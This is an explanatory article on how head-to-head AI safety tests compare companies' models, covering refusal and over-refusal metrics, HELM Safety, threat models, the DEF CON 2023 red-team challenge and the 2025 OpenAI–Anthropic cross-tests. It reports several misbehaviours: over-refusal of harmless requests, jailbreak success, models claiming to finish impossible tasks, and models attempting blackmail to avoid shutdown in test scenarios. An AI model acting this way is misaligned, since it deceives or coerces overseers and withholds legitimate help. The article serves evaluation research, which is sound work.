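# Comparing the safety of several companies' AI models in one public test

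## What a head-to-head safety test is

In a head-to-head safety test, one organisation puts AI models from several companies through the same trials and publishes the results side by side. The trials look for behaviour that most of the companies say they want to prevent, such as helping someone plan an attack or write a fraudulent email. Universities, non-profits, government agencies and AI companies have all run tests of this kind. The scores are often not enough to rank the companies by how careful they are, though readers tend to use them that way.

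### Two chatbots and two hundred requests

Suppose an organiser, the body that designs and publishes the comparison, wants to compare the chatbots of two developers, A and B. A developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it. The organiser writes 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones and sends all 200 to each chatbot. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether each answer counts as a failure. Large tests mostly use a model because people are slow and expensive.

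Chatbot A declines 95 of the harmful requests and chatbot B declines 90. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests a chatbot declines, and A does better on that measure alone. But A also declines 30 of the harmless requests, while B declines 2. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and test writers include requests designed to provoke it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes one widely used set, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe.

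A simple way to combine the two numbers is to subtract the over-refusal rate from the refusal rate, which gives a measure statisticians call Youden's J. Chatbot A gets 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and chatbot B gets 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so B now ranks above A. A system that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a system that refuses nothing.

Real models also produce this kind of reversal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology requests graded by danger, and the model that best distinguished the grades ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Among three releases of Anthropic's Opus model, the one that refused most had the lowest J. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models, though the 95% interval for a sample that size runs from roughly −0.46 to +0.41, so a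 moderate link remains possible. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful requests. A test made only of harmful requests would not reveal these reversals or measure over-refusal.

The results also depend on exactly what the organiser tested. "System" here means the model together with its settings, standing instructions and any filters. The configuration is the group of settings, including the model version and whether the model reasons at length before it answers. A safeguard layer is a filter outside the model that blocks requests or answers. The tester reaches the system through an endpoint, the online service that accepts requests, and one company may run different filters behind different endpoints. Small changes in configuration can affect results in unexpected ways. For example, OpenAI (2025)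 tested Anthropic's Claude models and found one attack scenario in which they held up better with reasoning switched off.

The example so far has not included red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate. Suppose testers make 400 attempts against chatbot A, spread over 40 forbidden goals, and 20 attempts succeed, reaching 10 different goals. The attack success rate is then 5% per attempt or 25% per goal. Both figures are correct, but readers learn very little from either one unless the organiser states the unit.

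Testers and judges may also favour some developers over others. In a blind test, the testers, the judges or both do not know which developer made each system.

### Ability, willingness and resistance

"Safety" in these tests covers at least three different quantities. Dangerous ability is how much the model could help with something harmful if it had no protections, and testers usually measure it with some of them removed. Willingness is how readily the model helps when somebody simply asks. Resistance is how reliably it refuses when somebody tries rewordings, false pretexts and other tricks known as jailbreaks.

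A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A weak model might agree to every request but give instructions too inaccurate to help an attacker. A very capable model might consistently refuse direct requests but comply with the first competent jailbreak. Partial answers are harder to classify. In *RefusalBench*, nine of the 18 models partly complied with requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone with the right expertise has to check whether those answers would have helped anyone build a weapon, because a count of refusals doesn't show this.

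*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) gives the clearest example of how models that refuse direct requests to break the rules can still differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. When testers asked directly, most leading models almost never broke the rules. The Claude models were close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was an outlier at 11.67%. When testers added jailbreaks, the differences widened sharply. Some models broke the rules far more often, while the Claude models stayed low. Judged on direct requests alone, most of the models would have seemed about equally safe. Other organisers measure resistance in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably.

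### Five forms of comparison

Organisers have settled on roughly five ways of doing this.

- In a public contest, outsiders attack several systems and the organiser counts what gets through. The DEF CON hacker conference hosted a well-known one in 2023, and the security company Gray Swan has run others since.
- With a fixed set of test requests, every system gets the same list, which makes the test cheap to repeat. Scale Labs pairs each adversarial request in its FORTRESS set with a harmless one and uses a panel of model judges. The industry consortium MLCommons warns that its own set consists of artificial single requests, leaves out longer conversations and carries "substantial uncertainty".
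- Companies can test each other's models. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed. OpenAI disclaimed any exact comparison, since each company had different access and knew its own models better. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* later reported talks on a new arrangement.
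- In covert testing, the tester uses the product as an ordinary customer would and does not warn the company. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, released GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026 after covertly using common platforms to create viable attack plans. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), all four gave information that the office thought could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. That is alarming, but it gives no order among the four.
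- Expert grading looks at the company instead of the model: reviewers read its policies and its record and award marks, as seven of them did for nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Why outsiders wanted common tests: HELM Safety

AI developers run their own safety tests and publish some of the results. But for a long time each company chose its own tests, so outsiders could not compare the results.

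In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) cited in *HELM Safety* an earlier survey that had counted 102 safety benchmarks (standard test sets) published since 2018. Developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on the leading models of early 2024. Outside testing did not fill the gap, because the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, and specialist firms had tested models before release in ways nobody else could check.

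The group then took 24 prominent models and five benchmarks and looked up which results the developers or the benchmarks' creators had already published. Of the 120 possible entries, only 17 were full results for the model in question, and another 9 covered an older version. Thirteen of the models had no result, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3.1. The only full results on AnthropicRedTeam, which Anthropic made, were for Anthropic's models, and the only full results on HarmBench were for OpenAI's.

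HELM Safety filled in the whole table. Its five benchmarks were:

- BBQ, 58,492 multiple-choice questions that probe for social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 plainly harmful requests
- HarmBench, 321 harmful requests on subjects such as chemical weapons and misinformation
- AnthropicRedTeam, 38,961 attacks from earlier red teaming
- XSTest, 450 requests, some safe and some unsafe

Each benchmark gave a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less risk, and the overall score was the simple average of the five. On every benchmark except BBQ, the score was the average of grades from two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The group chose these two partly because other candidates sometimes refused to grade answers. Stanford CRFM reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of one especially nasty set of answers.

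The same Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first among the systems tested. The group cautioned that this result applied to the June 2024 version, and that Anthropic had since released a newer one in October. They also declined to call any model safe, since five benchmarks cannot cover every risk.

A side experiment in the same post shows how much it matters whether a test measures willingness or resistance. The group gave nine models the same HarmBench requests twice, once plain and once with text added by an automated attack. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, and the ranking changed. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second place to fourth and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. The experiment was small, covering only these nine models and one type of attack.

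Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that HELM, the public leaderboard, requests each behaviour directly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. HELM's HarmBench score therefore does not measure how well a model resists those attacks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists one model per company from the October 2025 release. The last column below is recalculated from those figures without HarmBench.

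| Model (developer) | Average of five | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the difference between the companies comes from one benchmark, HarmBench. The six models' combined scores on the other four are within about 0.03 of each other, so averaging all five turns a very large gap on HarmBench into a modest one overall. An organiser who had left out HarmBench could honestly have reported that the companies were level. The models listed for two more companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no scores because HELM had not evaluated them.

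HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the software running as best they can and the leaderboards stay online, but the maintainers will add no new evaluations to them. The safety leaderboard had reached 81 models by version 1.17.0. Stanford AIMS Lab marks its HarmBench data as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. HELM Safety is now mainly a historical record, but it is useful because the organisers published the requests and answers along with the scores.

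### When a difference in scores counts

The widest gap in the table is on HarmBench, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. Over several hundred requests, a gap that large is not due to chance, and it is good evidence that in autumn 2025 Grok-4 was much more willing than GPT-5 to answer plainly harmful requests. The claim that OpenAI is safer than xAI is much broader, because it also covers each company's other models and later versions, the filters on its consumer products, and attackers who do more than ask. The average scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by only 0.01, and that gap might vanish with a different judge or a different list of requests.

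Readers of any of these tests need to know when a difference in scores justifies saying that one developer does better than another.

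## Deciding what the comparison should show

A gap in scores can support one claim about two developers but not another, so the organiser should first write down the claim the comparison is meant to test. This should be done before testing, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a claim to fit them.

### Three claims from one result

Suppose an organiser sends the same 500 harmful requests to systems A and B. A refuses 460 of them and B refuses 430. The organiser might then publish any of these sentences:

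- "A refused more of these 500 requests than B."
- "A is less likely than B to help this kind of attacker."
- "A's developer is more responsible than B's."

They are examples of what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims.

The description is the easiest to defend. The organiser needs an accurate record of the requests, the answers, the model versions and the rule for recognising a refusal. Anyone with that record can check the count. The description stays true even if the 500 requests look nothing like what a real attacker would send.

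To draw conclusions about requests that nobody has sent yet, the organiser needs some reason to think that the 500 test requests resemble them, and an estimate of how much the result would change with a different 500. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST worked with tests of ability, but the same reasoning applies to refusals.

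Besides sampling, three kinds of validity matter for A and B, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) checks evaluations for all three. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A system that opens with a refusal, for example, may still go on to help. Content validity is whether the test covers enough of what the claim is about, and 500 requests about fraud cannot support a claim about attackers in general. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, such as the phone app when the organiser tested only the endpoint for programmers.

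The evaluative claim needs everything above, an argument that refusing attackers is a good measure of responsibility, and evidence about the company's conduct, which a test of its product does not provide. A's developer may have thought hard about misuse, or may simply have trained the model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues would already count "A is safer than B" as evaluative, because it assumes that safety means a low attack success rate. They compare it with calling a medical treatment superior. Even solid proof that more patients survive does not show whether the side effects and cost are acceptable, and over-refusal is an obvious side effect here.

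### When two scores are comparable

A score estimates a true rate, called the target quantity (statisticians say "estimand"). Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an organiser who compares scores is really comparing target quantities, and that the comparison is sound if the target quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the scores measure them properly (measurement validity).

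In their analogy for the first condition, 65% of patients in a drug trial survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the researchers followed the new group for two years and the standard group for three. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise, but they would still measure survival over different periods.

They say no reasonable medical study would do this, but they found the same mistake in published work on jailbreaks. One team reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but it had 392 answers per goal to choose from for the new attack and only one for the older attack.

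Scores can also fail to measure what the organiser intends. Chouldechova and colleagues took another team's set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The other team had reported attack success above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken it as evidence that the models failed to follow the policy. A judge that makes more mistakes on B's answers than on A's can also create a gap in scores between two equally safe systems.

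Giving every system the same test does not guarantee either condition. If one developer has trained its model on the test requests, the test will make that model look safer than it is. A fair comparison sometimes requires different tests. To compare toxic speech in English and French, an organiser needs one definition of toxic speech but separate requests for each language.

The logic is hard to fault, but most of the worked examples compare attack methods on Llama 2, a model from 2023, rather than developers. Wider evidence still suggests that the problem is common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in the choice of what to measure, the tasks and the scoring, all of which undermined the resulting claims.

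### Writing down the threat model

To pin down the target quantity, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model, which is a statement of who is attacking, what they want, and what access and effort they have. Theirs has three parts:

- The success criterion, *s*, is the rule for deciding whether an answer to a given request counts as forbidden behaviour.
- The goal distribution, *D*, is the range of harmful things attackers want and how often each comes up.
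- The conditions, *C*, are the constraints, resources and information that attackers work with, such as how many attempts they get.

For an attacker who sends one request per goal, the target quantity is

α = Pr[ *s*(*R*; *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from *D*,

where *P* is the request and *R* is the system's answer under conditions *C*. In words, α is the chance that a goal picked at random from *D* gets a forbidden answer. The judge and the list of requests in an actual test are stand-ins for *s* and *D*, and usually imperfect ones.

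The criterion for counting an answer as unsafe can greatly change a model's score. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and scored the same answers using the methods of five benchmarks, all of which base their harm categories on AI providers' usage policies. For one set of requests, a method that checks for specific harmful details rated 12% of answers unsafe, while a method that counts almost any answer as unsafe rated 97% unsafe. The methods also used different judge models, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

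The goal distribution matters most when an organiser compares kinds of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a system may do worse on hate speech than on adult content simply because the hate speech requests were harder. They consider harmful requests from actual use a sounder basis for comparison, but outside organisers rarely have a company's logs. Without such requests, a narrow subject is safer than a broad one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed well for fraud and adult content but poorly for privacy, political campaigning and hate.

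The conditions can reverse a ranking. The figures below, which are invented, show the percentage of 100 harmful goals on which each person gets usable help from systems C and D.

| System | Careless user (one plain request) | Persistent attacker (up to 20 reworded attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 60% |
| D | 6% | 25% |

C might have a filter that catches dangerous requests in their usual wording but misses unusual wording. D might answer a few plain requests that it should decline, but still decline the rest when someone rephrases them. C would then be better against careless users, and D against persistent attackers.

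Whether C or D has the better average across the columns depends on how many people of each type there are. If a share *q* of the people with harmful goals are persistent, C helps 2 + 58*q* per cent of the whole group and D helps 6 + 19*q* per cent. C therefore helps fewer people when *q* is below about 10 per cent, and D helps fewer when it is above. This calculation ignores that a persistent attacker is likely to do more damage with the answer. An organiser has to choose whom the test is about, and cannot use a statistical method to make that choice.

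Jailbreaks substantially changed the safety rankings in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Meta's Llama models had looked robust against direct requests, but jailbreaks raised the attack success rates against them at least several-fold.

Harder conditions can also leave the models' order unchanged. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested 13 models as agents with access to tools, while a simulated user pressed them to break rules. The rate of unsafe actions was far higher over a full conversation than after one message, rising from 5% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 18% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. The longer conversations separated some ties but otherwise kept the models in the same order. An organiser cannot tell beforehand whether harder conditions will change the order, so a ranking under one threat model is weak evidence about the ranking under another.

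The precision of the claim also matters, because "A is among the safest systems we tested" would stay true under many changes of method that would make "A came fifth" false. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 models under many combinations of requests and scoring methods. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

### What "consistent" can mean

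Organisers often want to say that one developer's systems behave more consistently than another's. Consistency can mean several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same response when somebody repeats the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same outcome (refusal, partial help or full help) every time. The most consistent model, Gemma 3 12B, also refused least often, at 78.5%. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but was inconsistent on more of the requests. Anyone ranking these models has to decide whether consistency or refusal matters more.

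A consistency score only makes sense next to a refusal rate, because a chatbot can be consistently unsafe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. They used the formula for ordinary tasks. If an organiser applied it to harmful requests, a chatbot that always helped attackers would score 1, the same as one that always refused.

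Rabanser and colleagues classify rewording separately, as robustness. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote clusters of harmless requests that mean the same thing in different words. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of them, 4.65% and 4.66%. The researchers also measured how sharply each refusal clashed with the same model's acceptance of similar requests. By their index, about 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe clashes, against 0.4% of Qwen's.

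The evidence on translation has changed quickly. When government AI institutes tested two older open-weight models in ten languages, safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) covered 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and found almost no gap. Models answered unsafely 24.5% of the time in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, and 22.2% of the time in languages with plenty, a difference that chance could explain. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was at most one percentage point. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

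So the assumption that translation weakens every model is out of date, but the choice of languages can still change which model scores higher. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where higher scores are safer, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and GPT-4o scored 0.56. Across four languages including English, Gemini scored 0.53 and GPT-4o scored 0.57. English made up a quarter of the four-language set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

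Finally, a developer can be consistent or inconsistent across its own versions and products. This meaning of consistency is the closest to a claim about the company, and studies disagree about it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal behaviour was more stable within a family of models than between families, even over several generations. That result comes from testing open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen on requests about hateful text. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine newer models with their predecessors in tests where AI agents had an incentive to break rules to reach a target. Violations fell in five of the newer models and rose in four.

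A company's newer model can be less safe than its predecessor and still safer than its competitors' models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families and found that attacks succeeded more often on the newer Claude and GPT models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Claude remained the least harmful family and Pixtral the most harmful. An organiser could truthfully report that Claude was the safest of the four or that it was becoming less safe.

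Two versions of a model are too few to establish a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) looked at whether AI-written code that works is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between working code and secure code was smaller in the newest models than in the oldest, but it had widened in the versions between them.

Differences between one company's models can be larger still. In *BLINDSPOT*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions in 4% of full conversations, and its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 41%. Eight of the other eleven models tested fell between them. A claim about how "Anthropic's AI" behaves would therefore mean little unless it named the model.

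### When one failure is enough

A red teamer who wants to prove that a flaw exists needs only one good example, not a rate or a second system for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and leave such work outside their argument. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, likewise say that a successful attack demonstrates a weakness but does not establish how reliably the attack works or how much effort it takes. The US Government Accountability Office's covert test was work of this kind, so it did not need comparable rates for its four chatbots.

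This exemption no longer applies once the organiser writes that B had more flaws than A, because the number of flaws found depends on how long the testers spent on each system and what they tried. The lack of a known flaw in A also means little unless the organiser says how hard the testers looked.

### Registering the claim in advance

Standards bodies increasingly want evaluators to settle these questions first. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that starts with defining the objectives. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they can claim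 later. This advice does not cover red teaming, but the principle is easy to apply there too.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision the result will inform. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that assessors should, where feasible, set the standard of evidence before testing. It also warns against averages that let a strong result hide a serious weakness, as an average would hide system C's 60% in the invented table.

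Registration need not stop an organiser from reporting a surprise, as long as the report makes clear that the claim came after the data. For chatbots A and B, a registered claim could read like this:

> Between 1 and 14 March, the organiser will test chatbots A and B in English, with the settings an ordinary paying customer gets. The claim is that a fraudster with no technical training, who can send up to ten messages in a conversation, is less likely to get usable help from A than from B. The organiser will draw 300 goals at random from a list of frauds that police recorded last year and try each goal in five separate conversations with each chatbot. A conversation counts as a failure if two fraud investigators, who do not know which chatbot they are reading, agree that the answers would help someone commit the fraud. The organiser will report the share of conversations that fail and, separately,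 the share of goals for which the five outcomes differ. The claim will stand only if A's failure rate is at least five percentage points lower than B's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, and A's refusal rate on 300 similar but harmless requests is no more than two percentage points above B's. The result will apply only to these two chatbots, in English, on these dates and against this kind of attacker, and the organiser will not present it as a finding about which developer is more responsible.

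## Bringing companies into the test and getting access

To test the fraud claim above, the organiser would hold 1,500 conversations with each chatbot, each including up to ten messages from someone trying to commit fraud. If an ordinary customer did this, the company would have good reason to close the account. The organiser can ask for permission first, but the company can refuse or set conditions. In 2023 the organisers of a very large public test accepted conditions that made it impossible to compare the companies.

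### How eight companies came to DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas tried to make chatbots misbehave in 50-minute sessions. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists eight model suppliers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants held 17,469 conversations on 21 topics, such as legal misinformation, surveillance and bias.

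Three groups ran the Generative Red Team challenge: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that assesses algorithms. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, founder Sven Cattell describes how long it took to get the companies to agree.

Cattell had the idea for the test at DEF CON in 2022, where visitors enjoyed breaking image generators at a demonstration stand. Another group at the conference had already persuaded wary makers of medical devices to let hackers test their products, and its leader gave Cattell his notes. But participants would produce hate speech on site, which would break the conference's code of conduct. DEF CON told the organisers to come back once some companies had agreed to take part.

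A few companies were interested before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Users then published its harmful answers in articles and thousands of tweets without first giving OpenAI a chance to fix the problems, and the companies lost interest. Cattell's friends there still understood the plan, but the lawyers and communications staff saw the organisers as more outsiders who wanted to embarrass the companies. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

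Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, revived the plan. The organisers tested the format with 30 community college students, using an open-source model, and Carson held a trial event at the South by Southwest festival in March. Companies became much more interested after that. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the event because it fitted the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public.

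The White House's support also meant that taking part required approval from the top of each company. A company's own red team could agree to a hacking contest, but not to an event that the White House was going to announce. No company had firmly agreed by the end of March. The White House announced the event on 4 May with six of the eight suppliers, and Cohere and Meta joined later.

The final terms added two requirements. The organisers had to hide which company had made each model, which Cattell thought was feasible with so many models in the room. They also had to wait six months after the conference before disclosing what participants had found, following a process like the one for reporting software flaws.

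### Keys, laptops and graders

The organisers could not use ordinary accounts. Their keys, the codes that identify a customer to an endpoint, had to be exempt from bans for repeated requests about forbidden subjects and have high request limits. At a second trial, at Howard University in July, participants generated about 10,000 answers in an hour.

Someone also had to keep the keys safe, since a thief could have used one to misuse a model without losing access. Scale AI already stored similar keys because most of the companies paid it to collect human feedback for training, and it agreed to provide the testing platform.

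Participants worked on secured laptops, which the organisers hoped would reduce the temptation to publish findings early. Getting 200 of them was the hardest part of the physical set-up, according to Cattell. Google provided Chromebooks and configured them at the last minute, and participants used 156.

At Howard, about one grader for every five participants was enough to keep up with the submissions. At that ratio, 156 laptops in constant use would need about 31 graders. Cattell found that one person could do the first sorting, but final grading needed more than one. He lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions himself.

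The conference network caused more trouble than the models did. It dropped many data packets, and on Friday morning the login system used up people's registration codes before creating their accounts. The whole network failed for about half an hour at noon. For the next event, Cattell planned to run the contest platform on site and use the internet only to reach the models.

The organisers relied on the companies for prizes and help with the test's design, as well as for models and laptops. NVIDIA donated the prizes, three graphics cards worth about $4,500 each. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who led the design of the challenges, said in the press release that she had designed them "in equal partnership with the LLM companies", the White House and civil society. Companies under test therefore had a say in what it would cover, though this doesn't prove that anyone made it easier.

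### Why nobody could rank the eight companies

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary and part of the discussion from the organisers' 2024 report. The authors had no company labels on the conversations they analysed, so they could not calculate each company's failure rate. Hiding the names from participants was a sensible precaution against favouritism, but an organiser who wants to compare companies has to match the names to the results after marking.

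Labels alone would not have been enough, because the companies supplied different kinds of system. Some sent research models with little safety training, while others sent a model with layers of safeguards. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that NVIDIA's model had more protections and that at least one model had few or none. A ranking would partly have measured which companies chose to send a protected product.

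The attempts were uneven too, since participants could choose their challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of early results, lists 2,350 conversations about extracting a credit card number and 191 about overcorrection, where a model treats a minority group differently in an attempt to be fair. A model that happened to face more of the challenges that were easy for participants would have looked worse. The slides give the rate of accepted submissions as 45.39%, but judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384, which is 42.3%. The difference may be because some submissions were still waiting for a grade.

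The companies might not have allowed a ranking anyway. CyberScoop expected comparisons between the firms' models to be off limits in the final report, and Cattell told its reporter, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like."

The report therefore treated the eight models as a single group. It found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, so people could get a false or biased answer without meaning to. It also found that the models mostly matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote rather than pushing the user towards anything more extreme. These findings are useful, but they don't help anyone choose between the companies.

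The report's authors included staff of Cohere and Google, two of the companies in the test. The authors said they had worked independently. Before publication, they sent the report for review to all their partners, including the companies. Advance review can catch mistakes, but it lets a company object to a finding before the public sees it.

AI Village ran a different kind of event at DEF CON in 2024, using a single, named model, OLMo. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes it as less flashy and more procedural. Participants had to write proper reports of flaws instead of submitting single bad answers. Under the rules in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the model's supplier accepted or rejected each report, independent experts helped settle disputes, and all the data would become public shortly afterwards. *To Err is AI* (2024) adds that successful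 participants received cash. The second event was much more open than the first, but it tested only one model, so it allowed no comparison between models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025 and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. The companies named every model, which the DEF CON organisers had not been able to do.

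OpenAI tested four areas:

- Instruction hierarchy is whether a model puts its standing instructions above what a user asks. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on keeping a password secret. The Claude models did best when users tried to talk them out of their instructions.
- For jailbreaks, OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. Its o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse.
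- Hallucination means stating invented facts. Without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements.
- Scheming covers deceptive behaviour such as claiming to have finished an impossible task. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. Its o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

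Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report describes the methods. AI agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and researchers wrote fictional scenarios that gave the models a chance to do harm. An automated investigator also examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

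Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. All the models sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being shut down when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong motive. Wrongful refusals were rare, and o3 had the highest rate, at about 4% of some extreme cases.

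Each company reported some results that favoured its rival, which makes the reports more believable. The reports still don't show which company was safer. In Anthropic's tests, one OpenAI model did better than Opus 4, but three others helped most readily with misuse.

### Why neither company claimed an exact comparison

Both companies wanted to find out what the models might try to do in difficult situations, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. They also used tests they had built for their own purposes, which affected the scores in several ways.

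OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused conversations that human red teamers had written to defeat particular OpenAI models. Claude may have had other weaknesses that these conversations did not test for, so the test probably made Claude look better than it should have. OpenAI had likewise developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

When OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak results, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The automatic judge often marked polite redirections as failures, and the Claude models gave more of them.

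The products also had different features. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate layer of instructions from whoever builds an app on the model, and Claude had no equivalent. OpenAI left these messages out of the main comparison, which made the test more equal but less like the way many businesses use OpenAI's models. In a test where the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away answers, adding a developer message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98.

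Anthropic's tools worked better with its own models. It left out o3-pro because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports" (Anthropic's report, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). The unofficial summary adds that most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the answers, including those from competing models.

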